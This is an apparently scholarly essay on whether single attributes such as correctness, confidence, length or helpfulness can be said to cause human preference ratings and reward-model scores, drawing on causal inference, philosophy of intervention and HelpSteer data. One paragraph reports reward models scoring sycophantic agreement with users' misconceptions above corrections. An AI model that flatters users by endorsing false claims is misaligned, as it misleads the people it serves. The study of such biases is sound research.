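# Entangled Quality Attributes and the Limits of Single-Attribute Causal Claims About Preferences

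## What it means to say that one attribute causes a preference

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on judgments of their responses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes its basic form in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect judgments from raters, who may be people or other language models, and use those judgments to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its responses receive higher numbers from the reward model.

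People who study preference ratings or reward scores often explain them by naming one attribute of the response, such as its correctness, helpfulness, confidence or verbosity. They might say that raters preferred an answer because it was longer, or that a reward model gave it a high score because it sounded confident. This kind of explanation is a single-attribute causal claim. It implies that changing the attribute while holding all the others fixed would change the rating or reward. Before asking whether the claim is true, we have to ask whether it is possible to hold the others fixed, which is not obvious for many pairs of attributes.

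### From judgments to a reward

Raters either score each response separately or choose between responses. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) collected both kinds of judgment for the same texts. Raters saw a prompt with two responses and scored each response on five-point scales for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They then chose the better response, said whether it was slightly better, better or much better, and gave a written reason. They could also declare neither response valid. Three to five people judged each pair. The researchers averaged the three judgments that agreed most, discarded the tenth of tasks where even those three differed widely, and dropped the pairs whose average showed no preference, which left 7,118 pairs.

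Ratings and choices were related but different outcomes. When two responses had the same helpfulness score, the raters still consistently favoured one of them in 45.5% of cases. A claim about what raters reward should therefore specify whether it concerns ratings or choices. Lambert also notes that the chosen answer is only better than the alternative shown, and both may be wrong.

Most reward models learn from choices, by way of a formula for paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write r(x, y) for the reward of response y to prompt x. The probability that a rater picks y₁ over y₂ is then

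P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% probability of being chosen. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% probability, and one whose reward is higher by 2 has an 88% probability. To fit the model, developers choose the parameters that minimize the sum of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all pairs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences. Because the probabilities depend only on these differences, adding 100 to the reward of every response to a prompt would not change them, and a reward of 7 means nothing by itself.

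No attribute appears in this formula. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) points out that the training objective models only the label, not which dimensions of the responses decided it or how much each one weighed. If correct answers and long answers both usually win in the training data, the model can give higher scores for correctness, length or some blend of the two and fit the data about equally well.

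It matters which attribute caused a preference mostly because developers want to repair reward models, and the right repair depends on the cause. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) repeats a common complaint that reward models often give long responses high scores regardless of how helpful they are. If this fully explains the correlation between length and reward, removing the effect of length from the score is a clear improvement. But *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) counts part of that correlation as genuine, because longer responses sometimes contain more information, and a penalty on length would then also penalise the information.

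Sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users who are wrong, raises the same problem. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) sampled 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each prompt in a set containing misconceptions, and scored them with public reward models. On a considerable share of the prompts, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. This is worrying whatever the cause, but it does not settle whether agreement itself raised the scores, since agreeing responses may also be warmer, shorter or less hedged than corrections.

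### The effect of one attribute

Statisticians define causal effects in terms of potential outcomes. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (Feder, Keith and colleagues, 2021) reviews how this idea applies to text. In a drug trial, each patient has two potential outcomes, one with the drug and one without, and the difference between them is the drug's effect on that patient. Nobody can observe both outcomes, so researchers instead estimate the mean difference over many patients, called the average treatment effect.

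Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, a paper on measuring such effects by rewriting responses, define the quantity for reward models. Let X be a prompt, let Y(1) be a response that has some attribute and let Y(0) be the same response without it. With R as the reward, the average treatment effect of the attribute is

ATE = E[R(X, Y(1)) − R(X, Y(0))],

where E stands for the average over prompts and responses. Put a rater's score in place of R and the definition serves for raters as well.

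In the drug trial, a patient cannot both take the drug and not take it, so one outcome is never known. But a reward model can score any text, so the researcher could learn both outcomes if they had the other version of the text, with the attribute changed.

Reber and colleagues require the two responses to be identical in every aspect except the attribute. If the attribute is helpfulness, for example, both must have the same writing style, sentiment, topic and so on. This is hard to satisfy. If the attribute is confidence and the answer is "The bridge opened in 1932", a hedged version might read "I think the bridge opened in 1932, but I am not certain." The hedged version is more than twice as long, and it adds a statement about what the writer knows, which can itself be true or false. The extra length could be part of hedging or a separate attribute that should have stayed fixed. Padding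 the confident version until the lengths match would add something else. For "all else fixed" to mean anything, someone has to decide which changes belong to the attribute, and a text has to exist that makes only those changes.

The averaging involves a choice too. Hedging might greatly lower the rating of a correct answer and leave that of a wrong one unchanged, in which case the average effect depends on how many answers of each kind are included. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, make this choice explicit for pairwise judgments. They take the probability that a response with the attribute is preferred to one without it when the two match on every other attribute, and average it over those other attributes with weights that the analyst picks. Two studies of "the effect of confidence" can therefore report different numbers without either being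 mistaken, because they have different estimands (the exact quantities they are designed to estimate).

### Confounding and overlap

Comparing the average score of responses that have the attribute with the average score of those that lack it is not a reliable substitute for the missing texts, because the two groups may also differ in other ways. Reber and colleagues give an example. Suppose the strongly negative responses in a dataset also tend to contain more typos. The difference in average reward between positive and negative responses then includes whatever the reward model deducts for typos, and it can be large even if sentiment has no effect on the model's scores.

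Confounding occurs when something other than the attribute affects the score and is also correlated with the attribute. In text, the confounder is often another attribute of the same response, but it can also be the rater. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar imagine medical experts who write their own prompts. These experts ask about niche topics, get answers full of jargon, and like detailed answers, so jargon looks more popular in the data than it would be with other raters.

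The standard remedy is to compare like with like, for example confident and hedged responses that are all correct. This works only if the analyst has recorded every attribute that confounds the comparison. It also requires overlap: among responses alike in all other relevant attributes, some must have the attribute under study and some must lack it. This condition is written 0 < P(W = 1 | Z = z) < 1, where W is the attribute under study and Z is the other relevant attributes. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that concise answers are seldom complete, so a dataset may contain very few responses that are both, and the effect of concision among complete answers would have to be estimated from those few.

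In an invented example, raters have scored 1,000 responses. The analyst doesn't know that they care only about correctness, and that they give every correct response 8 and every wrong one 4. The last column of the table shows the ratings they would have given if they had cared only about confidence.

| Response | Number | Rating if only correctness counts | Rating if only confidence counts |
|---|---|---|---|
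| Confident, correct | 450 | 8 | 8 |
| Confident, wrong | 50 | 4 | 8 |
| Hedged, correct | 50 | 8 | 4 |
| Hedged, wrong | 450 | 4 | 4 |

The confident responses average (450 × 8 + 50 × 4)/500 = 7.6, and the hedged ones average (50 × 8 + 450 × 4)/500 = 4.4. Confidence therefore seems to be worth 3.2 points, even though its true effect is zero.

Comparing confident and hedged responses of equal correctness gives the right answer. Both average 8 when correct and 4 when wrong. The two accounts in the table predict the same ratings for the 900 of the 1,000 responses that are either confident and correct or hedged and wrong. So does any account that assigns one point to one attribute and three to the other, because these 900 responses show only the combined effect of both attributes. The 50 confident wrong answers show how confidence affects the rating of a wrong answer, and the 50 hedged correct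 answers show how hedging affects the rating of a correct one. Without these 100 responses, the two effects could not be separated, however many more confident correct or hedged wrong responses were collected.

If the ratings are equally noisy in every cell, these 1,000 responses therefore give an estimate of the effect of confidence only as precise as 360 responses spread evenly over the four cells would. If the small cells had 5 responses each instead of 50, with the total still at 1,000, the equivalent number of evenly spread responses would fall to about 40.

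Labelling errors also do the most damage in small cells. Suppose the analyst's fact-checker mislabels one response in ten at random. The cell marked "confident, wrong" now holds 45 wrong answers and 45 correct ones from the large cell, so it averages 6 instead of 4. The like-for-like comparison then overstates the effect of confidence by nearly two points.

Reward models have the same difficulty, as Kobalczyk and van der Schaar showed by deliberately creating it. They used UltraFeedback, a public dataset that scores responses from 0 to 5 on several attributes, including truthfulness and instruction-following. They generated the preferences themselves, from a reward that was one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction-following, and trained reward models that never saw either score. When the two scores had a correlation of 0.6 in the training data (it is 0.63 in the full dataset),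 the model picked the right response in 67.8% of new pairs with the same correlation, but in only 59.7% of pairs where the correlation was negative. The training correlation doesn't explain all of that drop, since the accuracy of a model trained on uncorrelated scores also fell, from 69.3% to 64.5%. But the gap widened steadily as the training correlation rose. Accuracy on new pairs that resembled the training data hardly changed, so an ordinary test on held-out data would have given little warning of the problem.

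### Where entanglement arises

Entanglement is any dependence between attributes that makes it hard to vary or score one of them alone. It can come from the attributes' definitions, the texts or the raters' judgments. If it comes from the definitions, a small cell in the table may be impossible to fill. If it comes from the texts, the cell may only be short of responses, and if it comes from the judgments, the cell may be full of mislabeled responses.

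When two attributes are entangled by definition, some combination of them is impossible. If a rating guide counts an answer as helpful only when it is correct, a helpful wrong answer cannot exist, so neither collecting more data nor writing new examples will produce one. "The effect of correctness with helpfulness held fixed" then refers to a change that cannot be made to any text. The solution is to define the attributes differently, which also changes the question.

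When the dependence lies in the texts, the missing responses are possible but rare. For example, a language model that is usually right when it sounds sure produces few confident errors, and work-related prompts tend to get formal answers. Someone can write or generate the missing responses, but it is difficult to do so without changing anything else.

Raters' judgments can make attributes dependent even when the definitions and the texts do not. A rater may take a confident tone as a sign that an answer is correct. Suppose the raters in the example do so for half of the 50 confident wrong answers, and give those 25 a rating of 8. Confidence then raises the average rating of a wrong answer from 4 to 6. But an analyst who relies on the raters' own judgments of correctness will miss this effect. Every answer they judged correct has an 8 and every answer they judged wrong has a 4, so confidence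 appears to make no difference within either group. High correlations between raters' scores on different attributes are common in preference data and can come from the definitions, the texts or the judgments, so an analyst cannot tell from the correlation alone whether to rewrite the guide, collect other texts or find another way to measure correctness.

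## Attributes that are partly defined by one another

Suppose someone asks an editor to make an answer more helpful but no more correct. Whether the editor can do this depends on what "helpful" means. Say the answer explains how to reset a router but names the wrong button. If "helpful" just means "correct", the request contradicts itself. If an answer must be correct to count as helpful, the editor cannot make this one helpful without correcting the button, but could improve an answer that named the right button and left out a step. If helpfulness is a total that includes correctness and completeness, the editor can raise it by adding missing steps and leaving the wrong button alone.

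The request makes sense under that last definition, but it amounts to asking for a more complete answer. Researchers who varied helpfulness while holding correctness fixed would therefore be measuring the effect of completeness.

### Four kinds of dependence

Helpfulness and correctness depend on each other here by definition, through the wording of the rating guide.

A longer answer usually makes more claims because the extra words state them. This is a relation of constitution, and it would be odd to call it causal, since the claims don't come after the words. But neither attribute is part of the other's definition, so an editor can change the length without changing the number of claims by repeating a sentence or cutting padding. Only extreme combinations, such as forty claims in ten words, are impossible.

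One attribute of a text can cause another while the text is being written. A language model generates each part of a response based on what came before, so a confident but wrong opening may lead it to make more errors as it defends the mistake. Softening the opening before the model continues might prevent those errors. An experimenter who wants to change only the tone can instead soften the opening of the finished answer, which leaves the later errors in place.

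Attributes can also be merely correlated. If legal questions tend to get formal, long answers, formality and length will rise together across a dataset even if neither affects the other. An editor can change either one without changing the other, and a researcher can look for short, formal answers to other kinds of questions.

### When there are several ways to make the same change

A total creates a difficulty even when nobody wants to hold its components fixed, because there may be several ways to change it, with different effects. Spirtes and Scheines give a hypothetical example in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*. Researchers conclude from observation that high total cholesterol causes heart disease, and they recommend diets that lower it. They don't know that total cholesterol combines LDL, which causes heart disease, and HDL, which prevents it. Different diets change the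 two in different proportions, so experiments with different diets give different results.

The table shows the probabilities in this case, and in a second case where the total is all that matters.

| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Heart disease, first case | Heart disease, second case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| High | Low | Medium | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Low | High | Medium | 0.8 | 0.3 |
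| High | High | High | 0.3 | 0.8 |

If a doctor sets a patient's total cholesterol to medium, the probability of heart disease is 0.1 with high HDL and low LDL, but 0.8 with low HDL and high LDL. Spirtes and Scheines call a manipulation ambiguous when, as here, the value of the variable does not determine the values of the underlying causes.

Observing more patients doesn't determine the effect of setting total cholesterol to medium. In the hypothetical population, 20% of people have high HDL and 40% have high LDL, independently of each other, which makes the overall rate of heart disease about 48%. Setting the total to medium could lower that rate to 10% or raise it to 80%, depending on how it is done. Among people whose total is already medium, the rate is (0.12 × 0.1 + 0.32 × 0.8)/0.44, or about 61%. This is an average over the mixture of people with medium cholesterol, and neither way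 of setting the total would produce it.

A randomized trial of a drug that raised HDL would yield a probability of 0.1, and its data would not show that another drug could have produced 0.8. Spirtes and Scheines therefore consider the single figure misleading and think the most informative answer is to give both. One could also assign probabilities to the different ways of reaching the total, or just answer "can't tell".

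In the second case, both ways of reaching a medium total give a 0.3 probability of heart disease. The effect on heart disease is therefore determinate, and a doctor who has never heard of HDL could predict it correctly. But HDL also causes another disease in this example, with a probability of 0.9 when HDL is high and 0.2 when it is low, so setting the total to medium still has no single effect on that disease.

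Both cases also apply to helpfulness, because the argument isn't specific to cholesterol. Under a scoring guide, an answer might earn one point of helpfulness for being correct and another for being complete. Suppose raters give 4 to an answer that is neither, 5 to one that is only complete, 8 to one that is only correct and 9 to one that is both. Raising helpfulness from zero to one then adds 1 to the rating if the answer becomes complete, or 4 if it becomes correct.

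Suppose two teams ask people to rewrite bad answers to raise their helpfulness by one point. The first team's writers add missing steps in 70% of the answers and fix the mistake in the other 30%, perhaps because of how the team worded its instructions. The average gain is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 4 = 1.9. The second team's writers do the reverse, and the average gain is 3.1. Both teams may have assigned answers at random and correctly measured the effect of their own rewrites. But a developer could not use 1.9 as the value of a point of helpfulness to predict the result of the next batch.

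If the raters instead added 2 points for either improvement, the proportions wouldn't matter. "One point of helpfulness adds 2 to the rating" would be true whichever improvement earned the point. That claim might still be useless for predicting something else, such as whether readers press the wrong button.

Data can help distinguish the two cases. Once someone's total cholesterol is known, their HDL helps predict heart disease only if the components matter separately. Similarly, an analyst who has scores for the components of helpfulness can check whether, among equally helpful responses, the correct ones get higher ratings. Wang and colleagues' raters often favoured one of two responses with equal helpfulness scores. This weakly suggests that components matter separately, but two responses with the same score on a five-point scale may still differ somewhat in helpfulness.

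Sometimes an analyst can detect the problem without measuring the components. Casini, Moneta and Capasso (2021), in *Variable Definition and Independent Components*, suppose that researchers have recorded only total cholesterol and two diseases, one caused by HDL and the other by LDL. The diseases are unrelated in the whole population but become related among people with the same total, because someone with a medium total and low HDL must have high LDL. Standard algorithms that infer causes from such patterns would wrongly identify the diseases as causes of total cholesterol. Researchers can avoid this error by checking where each variable's variation comes from. All the variation in total cholesterol comes from sources that also affect the diseases, which reveals that it is a total. Helpfulness scores would be harder to identify as totals in this way, because raters' inconsistency adds some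 variation that no other variable shares.

### What counts as changing one attribute

Interventionist theories of causation hold, roughly, that X causes Y if changing X in the right way would change Y. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes the right kind of change as "surgical", meaning that it can affect Y only through X. Giving patients a drug may fail this test. If taking any pill makes them expect to recover, and the expectation helps, they may get better even though the drug does nothing.

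The philosophers James Woodward and Christopher Hitchcock spelled out conditions for such a change, which they call an intervention. Suppose X is an answer's confidence, Y is its rating, and the intervention is an editor's rewrite.

- The rewrite alone must determine how confident the answer sounds, whatever the original writer knew or felt.
- The rewrite must not affect the rating by a route that bypasses confidence. An editor who also corrects a typo breaks this condition.
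- Nothing that leads to the rewrite may affect the rating by another route. An editor who chooses the weakest answers to hedge breaks this one, because their weakness also lowers their ratings.
- The rewrite must leave all other causes of the rating as they were, except those through which confidence itself has its effect.

An intervention is called fat-handed when it directly changes other variables as well as its target. *Intervening on time derivatives* (Friend, 2021) discusses a standard example in which doctors want to know whether vitamin E improves the health of a baby in an incubator. To give the injection, they have to open the incubator, which changes the oxygen level and air pressure, and these also affect the baby's health. A second experimenter could solve this by restoring the oxygen and pressure in the room at the same moment. Adding "I think" to an answer is also fat-handed,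 because it changes the length. That change is harder to undo, because padding an answer to equalize the lengths introduces other changes.

Whether an intervention looks fat-handed depends on which variables the researcher has listed. Spirtes, in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, notes that the same action may or may not count as a manipulation of a given variable, depending on which other variables are described. If a study records only confidence and correctness, adding "I think" changes just one recorded variable, confidence. If the study also records length, the same edit changes two. Raters can still respond to length even when the study doesn't record it.

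All of this assumes that one variable can be changed while the others stay fixed. Woodward, in *Downward Causation and Levels*, calls this requirement independent fixability. A set of variables meets it if they could be set to any combination of their values. Logic, mathematics and the meanings of the words must allow each combination, but nobody needs the practical means to produce it. Saying "hello" and saying "hello" loudly fail the test, because nobody can do the second without doing the first. So it makes no sense to ask whether one causes the other.

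Two variables can pass the test even if one describes a whole and the other describes its parts. A nerve cell's membrane contains channels that let charged particles through, and the voltage across the whole membrane affects how well the channels conduct. Woodward answers the objection that a whole cannot act on its own parts by arguing that the voltage and the conductances are separate variables, since the physiologists Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley used a device to hold the voltage at chosen levels whatever the channels were doing. Likewise, a sentence is part of an answer, but an editor can set the sentence's tone and the answer's length separately.

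Confidence and correctness pass the test as a pair, and so do correctness and completeness. Helpfulness and correctness fail it under the two-point guide, because an answer that earns both points must be correct and one that earns neither must be wrong.

However, checking attributes in pairs is not enough, because two attributes can jointly determine a third. For example, we can call an answer's confidence justified if the answer is confident and right, or hedged and wrong. Any two of confidence, correctness and justification can occur in any combination, but together they determine the third. Nobody could therefore measure the effect of confidence while holding both correctness and justification fixed. There is also no experiment that could distinguish "raters like confidence in right answers and dislike it in wrong ones" from "raters like justified confidence", because both describe the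 same ratings.

### What to hold fixed when one attribute includes another

When one attribute is the total of others, it is impossible to change one part while holding everything else fixed. If total cholesterol is HDL plus LDL, nobody can change LDL while keeping both HDL and the total the same. Taken literally, the usual advice to hold everything else fixed would imply, absurdly, that LDL has no effect on heart disease.

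Philosophers have mostly argued about this in relation to the mind. Many believe that mental states supervene on brain states, meaning that a person's mental state cannot differ without some difference in the brain. Baumgartner (2009) argued that, if so, no intervention can isolate a mental state's effect, because the brain state always changes too. Gebharter and Sekatskaya (2024) still count the wider argument, that physical causes leave mental states nothing to cause, among the most prominent objections to mental causation. Woodward (2011), in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, replied that such arguments rest on mistaken assumptions about what to hold fixed. On this view, a researcher should not try to hold fixed variables tied to X by definition or supervenience, and an intervention may change them along with X.

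For the effect of correctness, this is good advice. In the example with the two-point guide, correct answers get 4 points more than wrong ones that are equally complete. An analyst who held helpfulness fixed instead would have to compare correct but incomplete answers, rated 8, with complete but wrong answers, rated 5. The difference of 3 is the effect of correctness minus the effect of completeness. Anyone who controls for helpfulness in a study of correctness makes this comparison, to the extent that helpfulness is such a total.

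The advice is less satisfactory when helpfulness is the supposed cause. Suppose an editor makes answers more helpful, partly by correcting them, and the answers get higher ratings. The raters may care about helpfulness, or they may care only about correctness. Baetu makes this objection to Woodward's reply in general in *How interventionist accounts of causation work in experimental practice*. When two variables change together, we cannot tell from an experiment which one explains the result, and arguing that it would be illegitimate to control for one of them does not rule that one out as the explanation.

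Baetu also doubts that definitions can settle anything about causes. Researchers could define "total cholesterol" by another formula without affecting anyone's heart. If they instead use the formula to claim that all the cholesterol in blood is of one kind or the other, it is a hypothesis, and they can study how the body converts one kind into the other as an ordinary causal process. This seems too hasty as a reply about LDL, because the arithmetic still prevents anyone from changing one of the three quantities while holding the other two fixed. But the argument applies well to helpfulness, because the people who write a rating guide choose its components and their weights. Revising the guide can therefore change the "effect of helpfulness" even if no rater's tastes have changed.

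Friend objects instead that Woodward's amended rule can give the wrong result. A speed gun's reading depends on a car's velocity, not its distance from the gun. Velocity and position are logically connected, since position is the starting point plus the velocity added up over time. If this connection means that position need not be held fixed, then pressing the accelerator counts as an intervention on velocity that changes the reading. But it also changes the car's position, so by the same reasoning position causes the reading too, which is false. Friend would have the driver start further back, at a distance calculated from the planned speed, so that the car is in the same place when the gun takes its reading. The changes to speed and starting point depend on each other, which the original conditions forbid, but this does no harm as long as velocity differs at the time of the reading and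 position does not.

Friend suggests that the same method could work for a whole and its parts. In his example, a jury of ten decides by majority, and one juror's anxiety depends on both her own vote and the verdict. To find the effect of her vote alone, an experimenter would change it and change another juror's vote the other way, so that the verdict stays the same. This works because the other votes affect her anxiety only through the verdict. Separating correctness from helpfulness in this way would require another component of helpfulness that raters care about only because it adds to the total, and it is hard to think of one. Completeness does not qualify because raters may like complete answers for their own sake, which is why the comparison at equal helpfulness gave 3 instead of 4.

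A condition that Woodward states elsewhere is a better solution. An enormous number of arrangements of molecules can give a gas the same temperature, and temperature counts as a cause of pressure only because all of them, or almost all, have the same effect on the pressure. An experimenter can apply this condition to helpfulness by improving some answers only in correctness and others only in completeness. If both improvements raise ratings equally, helpfulness is a fair summary of what the raters reward. If only the corrections raise ratings, the rival explanation was right. This test meets Baetu's objection, but an experimenter who has measured the two effects separately has little further use for a claim about helpfulness.

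### How precise the change has to be

Some researchers think one should specify the intervention before asking a causal question. Dong (2022), in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, attributes this view to the epidemiologists Miguel Hernán and Sarah Taubman, among others. They hold that a variable X is suitable for studying effects on Y only if there are well-defined interventions on X with respect to Y. The statistician Paul Holland was stricter and counted only treatments, such as drugs and diets, as causes. Obesity and race are attributes, which nobody can change without also changing other characteristics of the person.

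Holland's rule would exclude nearly every claim about why raters prefer an answer, because nobody can change an attribute such as confidence without changing the answer's words. Even the milder demand is hard to meet if "well-defined" has to mean "perfectly specified", because there are countless slightly different ways to hedge a sentence.

Dong answers that the effect only needs to be sufficiently well-defined, and that the intervention must identify it reasonably unambiguously, given the study's purpose and available resources. How well-defined the effect is also depends on the outcome. Interventions on total cholesterol may be too ambiguous for studying heart disease but adequate for studying some other condition. Casini and colleagues add that the definition depends on the other variables under study, so total cholesterol can be ill-defined in one set of variables and well-defined in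 another.

Vagueness is then a matter of degree, and an experimenter can measure it. If adding "I think", "probably" or "as far as I know" lowers an answer's rating by 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 points respectively, then "hedging lowers ratings by about a point" is a useful claim, even though nobody has defined hedging exactly. But if an extra point of helpfulness raises the rating by 1 or 4 points depending on what made the answer more helpful, a claim about the effect of helpfulness is too vague to be much use. It is then sensible to choose other variables, and Woodward (2015) argues in *The Problem of Variable Choice* that some choices are better than others for causal analysis. For most purposes, correctness and completeness would be better variables than helpfulness.

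Tolerance for vagueness does nothing, though, for combinations that the definitions rule out.

### Which attributes an editor could separate

Whether the barrier is conceptual or practical depends on the definitions in use, so the table states them where they matter.

| Attributes | Could an editor change one and keep the rest? | Barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness and correctness, if only correct answers count as helpful | Not if the answer is wrong and has to become helpful | Conceptual |
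| Helpfulness and correctness, if helpfulness is a total | Often, but only by changing another component | Conceptual |
| Confidence, correctness and justified confidence | Not one alone; at least two must change | Conceptual |
| Agreement with a user's claim and correctness about it | Not for a given claim | Conceptual, within one prompt |
| Confidence and correctness about the subject | Yes | Practical |
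| Length and number of claims | Yes, except at the extremes | Practical |
| Formality and length | Yes | Practical |

A response can agree with the user and be correct only if the user is right. If a user says that a bridge opened in 1942 when it opened in 1932, any response that agrees about the date is wrong. Researchers can get examples of all four combinations of agreement and correctness by also including prompts in which the user has the date right. But the prompt then varies as well as the response, so they have to assume that raters treat the two kinds of prompt alike in other respects.

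Confidence and correctness can be separated only if correctness depends solely on what the answer says about its subject. If a guide also counts it as an error when an answer sounds surer than its writer is, correctness depends partly on confidence, and the difficulty of separating the two becomes conceptual rather than practical.

Whether verbosity is partly defined by another attribute also depends on the definition used. If verbosity means the number of words, an editor can raise it by adding useful detail or by repeating what is already there. Raters will probably not treat these alike, so the manipulation is ambiguous. If verbosity means words that add nothing, the editor can raise it only by repetition. Under this definition, a response made up entirely of useful detail cannot be verbose, however long it is, so a finding that raters dislike verbosity would not show whether they dislike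 length.

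## How raters' scores on different attributes run together

When a rater scores an answer on several attributes, the scores tend to rise and fall together, even if the rating guide defines each attribute separately. Edward Thorndike found the same pattern in ratings of people in 1920, when he analysed US Army officers' ratings of their men's physique, intelligence, leadership and character. *Procedures in employment psychology*, an early textbook on selecting workers, reports some of the figures. One officer's ratings of 137 aviation cadets for intelligence had a correlation of 0.51 with his ratings for physique, 0.58 with those for leadership and 0.64 with those for character. (A correlation of 0 means two scores have no linear relation, and 1 means either predicts the other perfectly.) When eight officers rated the same men, the correlation between general ability as an officer and skill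 at flying averaged 0.67.

Thorndike thought such correlations "too high and too even". They looked too high because a cadet's build can hardly reveal that much about his intelligence, and because flying is a specialised skill. They looked too even because intelligence should be much more closely related to leadership than to physique, yet its correlations with the two differ by only 0.07. Thorndike concluded that each officer had formed a general opinion of the man and let it colour every rating. Psychologists call this the halo effect. Halo is the part of the correlation between a rater's scores that comes from such an overall impression rather than from the thing rated.

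### What a correlation can hide

A little algebra shows how halo could produce both features. Suppose each score is the man's true standing on a trait plus the officer's overall impression of him, and the same impression goes into every score. Let the true standings have variance 1 and correlation ρ, and let the impression have variance v and be unrelated to them. The correlation between the scores is then

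(ρ + v)/(1 + v).

If the impression varies as much as the true standings do (v = 1), true correlations of 0.02, 0.16 and 0.28 become 0.51, 0.58 and 0.64, which are the cadets' figures. Halo here raises all three correlations and halves the differences between them.

But true correlations of 0.51, 0.58 and 0.64 with no halo would produce the same figures. Thorndike had to guess how closely intelligence and physique are really correlated, and his guess was reasonable but didn't come from the data. Halo and true correlation are even harder to separate in practice than in the formula, because an officer's impression of a man usually depends partly on the man's real qualities.

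In a 1993 research review, Murphy and colleagues wrote that psychologists had assumed for most of the century that halo error was common, inflated the correlations between ratings, was harmful, and should be removed. They judged every major element of this view to be wrong or problematic. Because nobody had found a way to separate true correlation from illusory correlation, they proposed a moratorium on using "halo indices", numbers meant to measure how much halo a set of ratings contains, as outcomes in applied research.

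The warning applies to ratings of text. To show a halo effect, a researcher needs evidence besides the ratings, such as an independent check of the facts or a change that affects the rater's impression but not the facts.

### Helpfulness and correctness in HelpSteer

Researchers at NVIDIA have published two datasets in which people scored chatbot responses on five attributes, each from 0 to 4. *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) has 37,120 responses, each scored by one of about 200 raters. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) has 21,362 responses, mostly from stronger language models, each scored by at least three of about 1,000 raters. The table gives each attribute's correlation with helpfulness.

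| Attribute | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| Length in characters | 0.20 | 0.08 |

In HelpSteer2, correctness and helpfulness scores have a correlation of 0.94, which is very high for two attributes with different names. Correctness accounts for 89% of the variance in helpfulness, and a prediction of helpfulness from correctness alone is typically off by about 0.4 points.

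In both rating guides, correctness covers completeness as well as truth. A response gets full marks only if it leaves out no necessary detail, and it gets 0 if it attempts the wrong task. A correlation between correctness and helpfulness scores therefore doesn't show that raters care most about whether an answer is true. One worked example in the HelpSteer guide asks for a two-sentence summary of a paragraph about blue light. A response that copies the paragraph's first sentence, and so contains no mistake about what the paragraph says, gets 1 for correctness and 0 for helpfulness. Raters who learn from examples like this will score the two attributes similarly, however carefully they judge.

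We therefore can't tell from the correctness score how much raters value truth in particular. Under the HelpSteer2 guide, raters also ticked separate boxes for incorrect information, irrelevant information and missing key information. Those boxes would be a better starting point for studying truth and completeness separately.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the correlation rose from 0.85 to 0.94 because nearly all the newer responses were coherent, which left factual accuracy to determine how helpful they were. That may be part of the reason, but helpfulness scores were also more spread out in HelpSteer2, with a standard deviation of 1.27 instead of 0.98, and a wider spread raises a correlation even if the relationship stays the same. If helpfulness had scattered around its predicted value as much as in the first dataset, the wider spread alone would have raised the correlation from 0.85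 to about 0.92. Averaging several raters' scores also removes some random error, which would raise it further.

Definitions and spread probably don't fully explain why the scores are correlated, however. HelpSteer2 reports agreement between raters as weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. After about half of all annotations had been discarded, kappa was 0.79 for both helpfulness and correctness. If that is treated as the reliability of one rater, the average of three raters has a reliability of about 0.92. If raters' errors about helpfulness were unrelated to their errors about correctness, the correlation between the two averages could then be at most about 0.92, even if the underlying qualities matched perfectly. The actual correlation is higher, so it seems that a rater who scored a response higher than the others did on one attribute tended to do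 the same on the other.

This calculation is rough, since kappa only approximates reliability, but it suggests that some of the 0.94 comes from the raters' judgments rather than from the texts or the guide. It doesn't prove halo, because a rater who overlooks a false statement will overrate the response's correctness and, reasonably given that mistake, its helpfulness.

Coherence raises a similar suspicion in the first dataset. Correctness alone accounts for 72.7% of the variance in helpfulness there, and adding coherence, complexity and verbosity raises this only to 73.0%. Coherence has a correlation of 0.63 with helpfulness, so it can add this little only if its correlation with correctness is roughly 0.7 to 0.8. Such overlap also makes it hard to separate the two attributes' contributions in a regression. Muddled answers may well be wrong more often, but they may also just look wrong to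 the rater, who scored both attributes.

The fall in the verbosity correlation, from 0.26 to 0.06, is equally ambiguous. Wang and colleagues take it to mean that verbosity influenced the newer raters less. But the responses had also grown longer, from an average of 497 characters to 1,493. The guide also counts both repetition and "rich and insightful detail" as verbosity. If raters dislike repetition and like detail, the effects can cancel out and leave a correlation near zero.

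### What raters give as their reasons

Raters' written reasons for choosing between HelpSteer2 responses might help settle these questions. Wang and colleagues had a language model classify 6,618 of these explanations. It classified 77.5% as discussing helpfulness, 61.4% correctness or completeness, 30.3% coherence, 23.6% verbosity and 8.0% complexity. A keyword count gave much lower percentages because it covered only the 500 most frequent words, but correctness and helpfulness were still the most common attributes and complexity the least common.

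The finer categories support the suspicion about what "correctness" means in this data. The model classified 63.7% of the explanations as discussing how informative the responses were, but only 16.0% as discussing how truthful they were. So when these raters wrote about what the guide called correctness, they seem to have written mostly about how much an answer told them. (The categories overlap, and a rater who found both answers true would have had no reason to bring it up.)

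The raters' explanations rarely mentioned tone. Only 5.9% mentioned any of ten stylistic qualities such as friendliness, humour or persuasiveness, and 0.3% mentioned how authoritative or assertive a response was. Wang and colleagues took this as a sign that their instructions had kept raters focused on substance.

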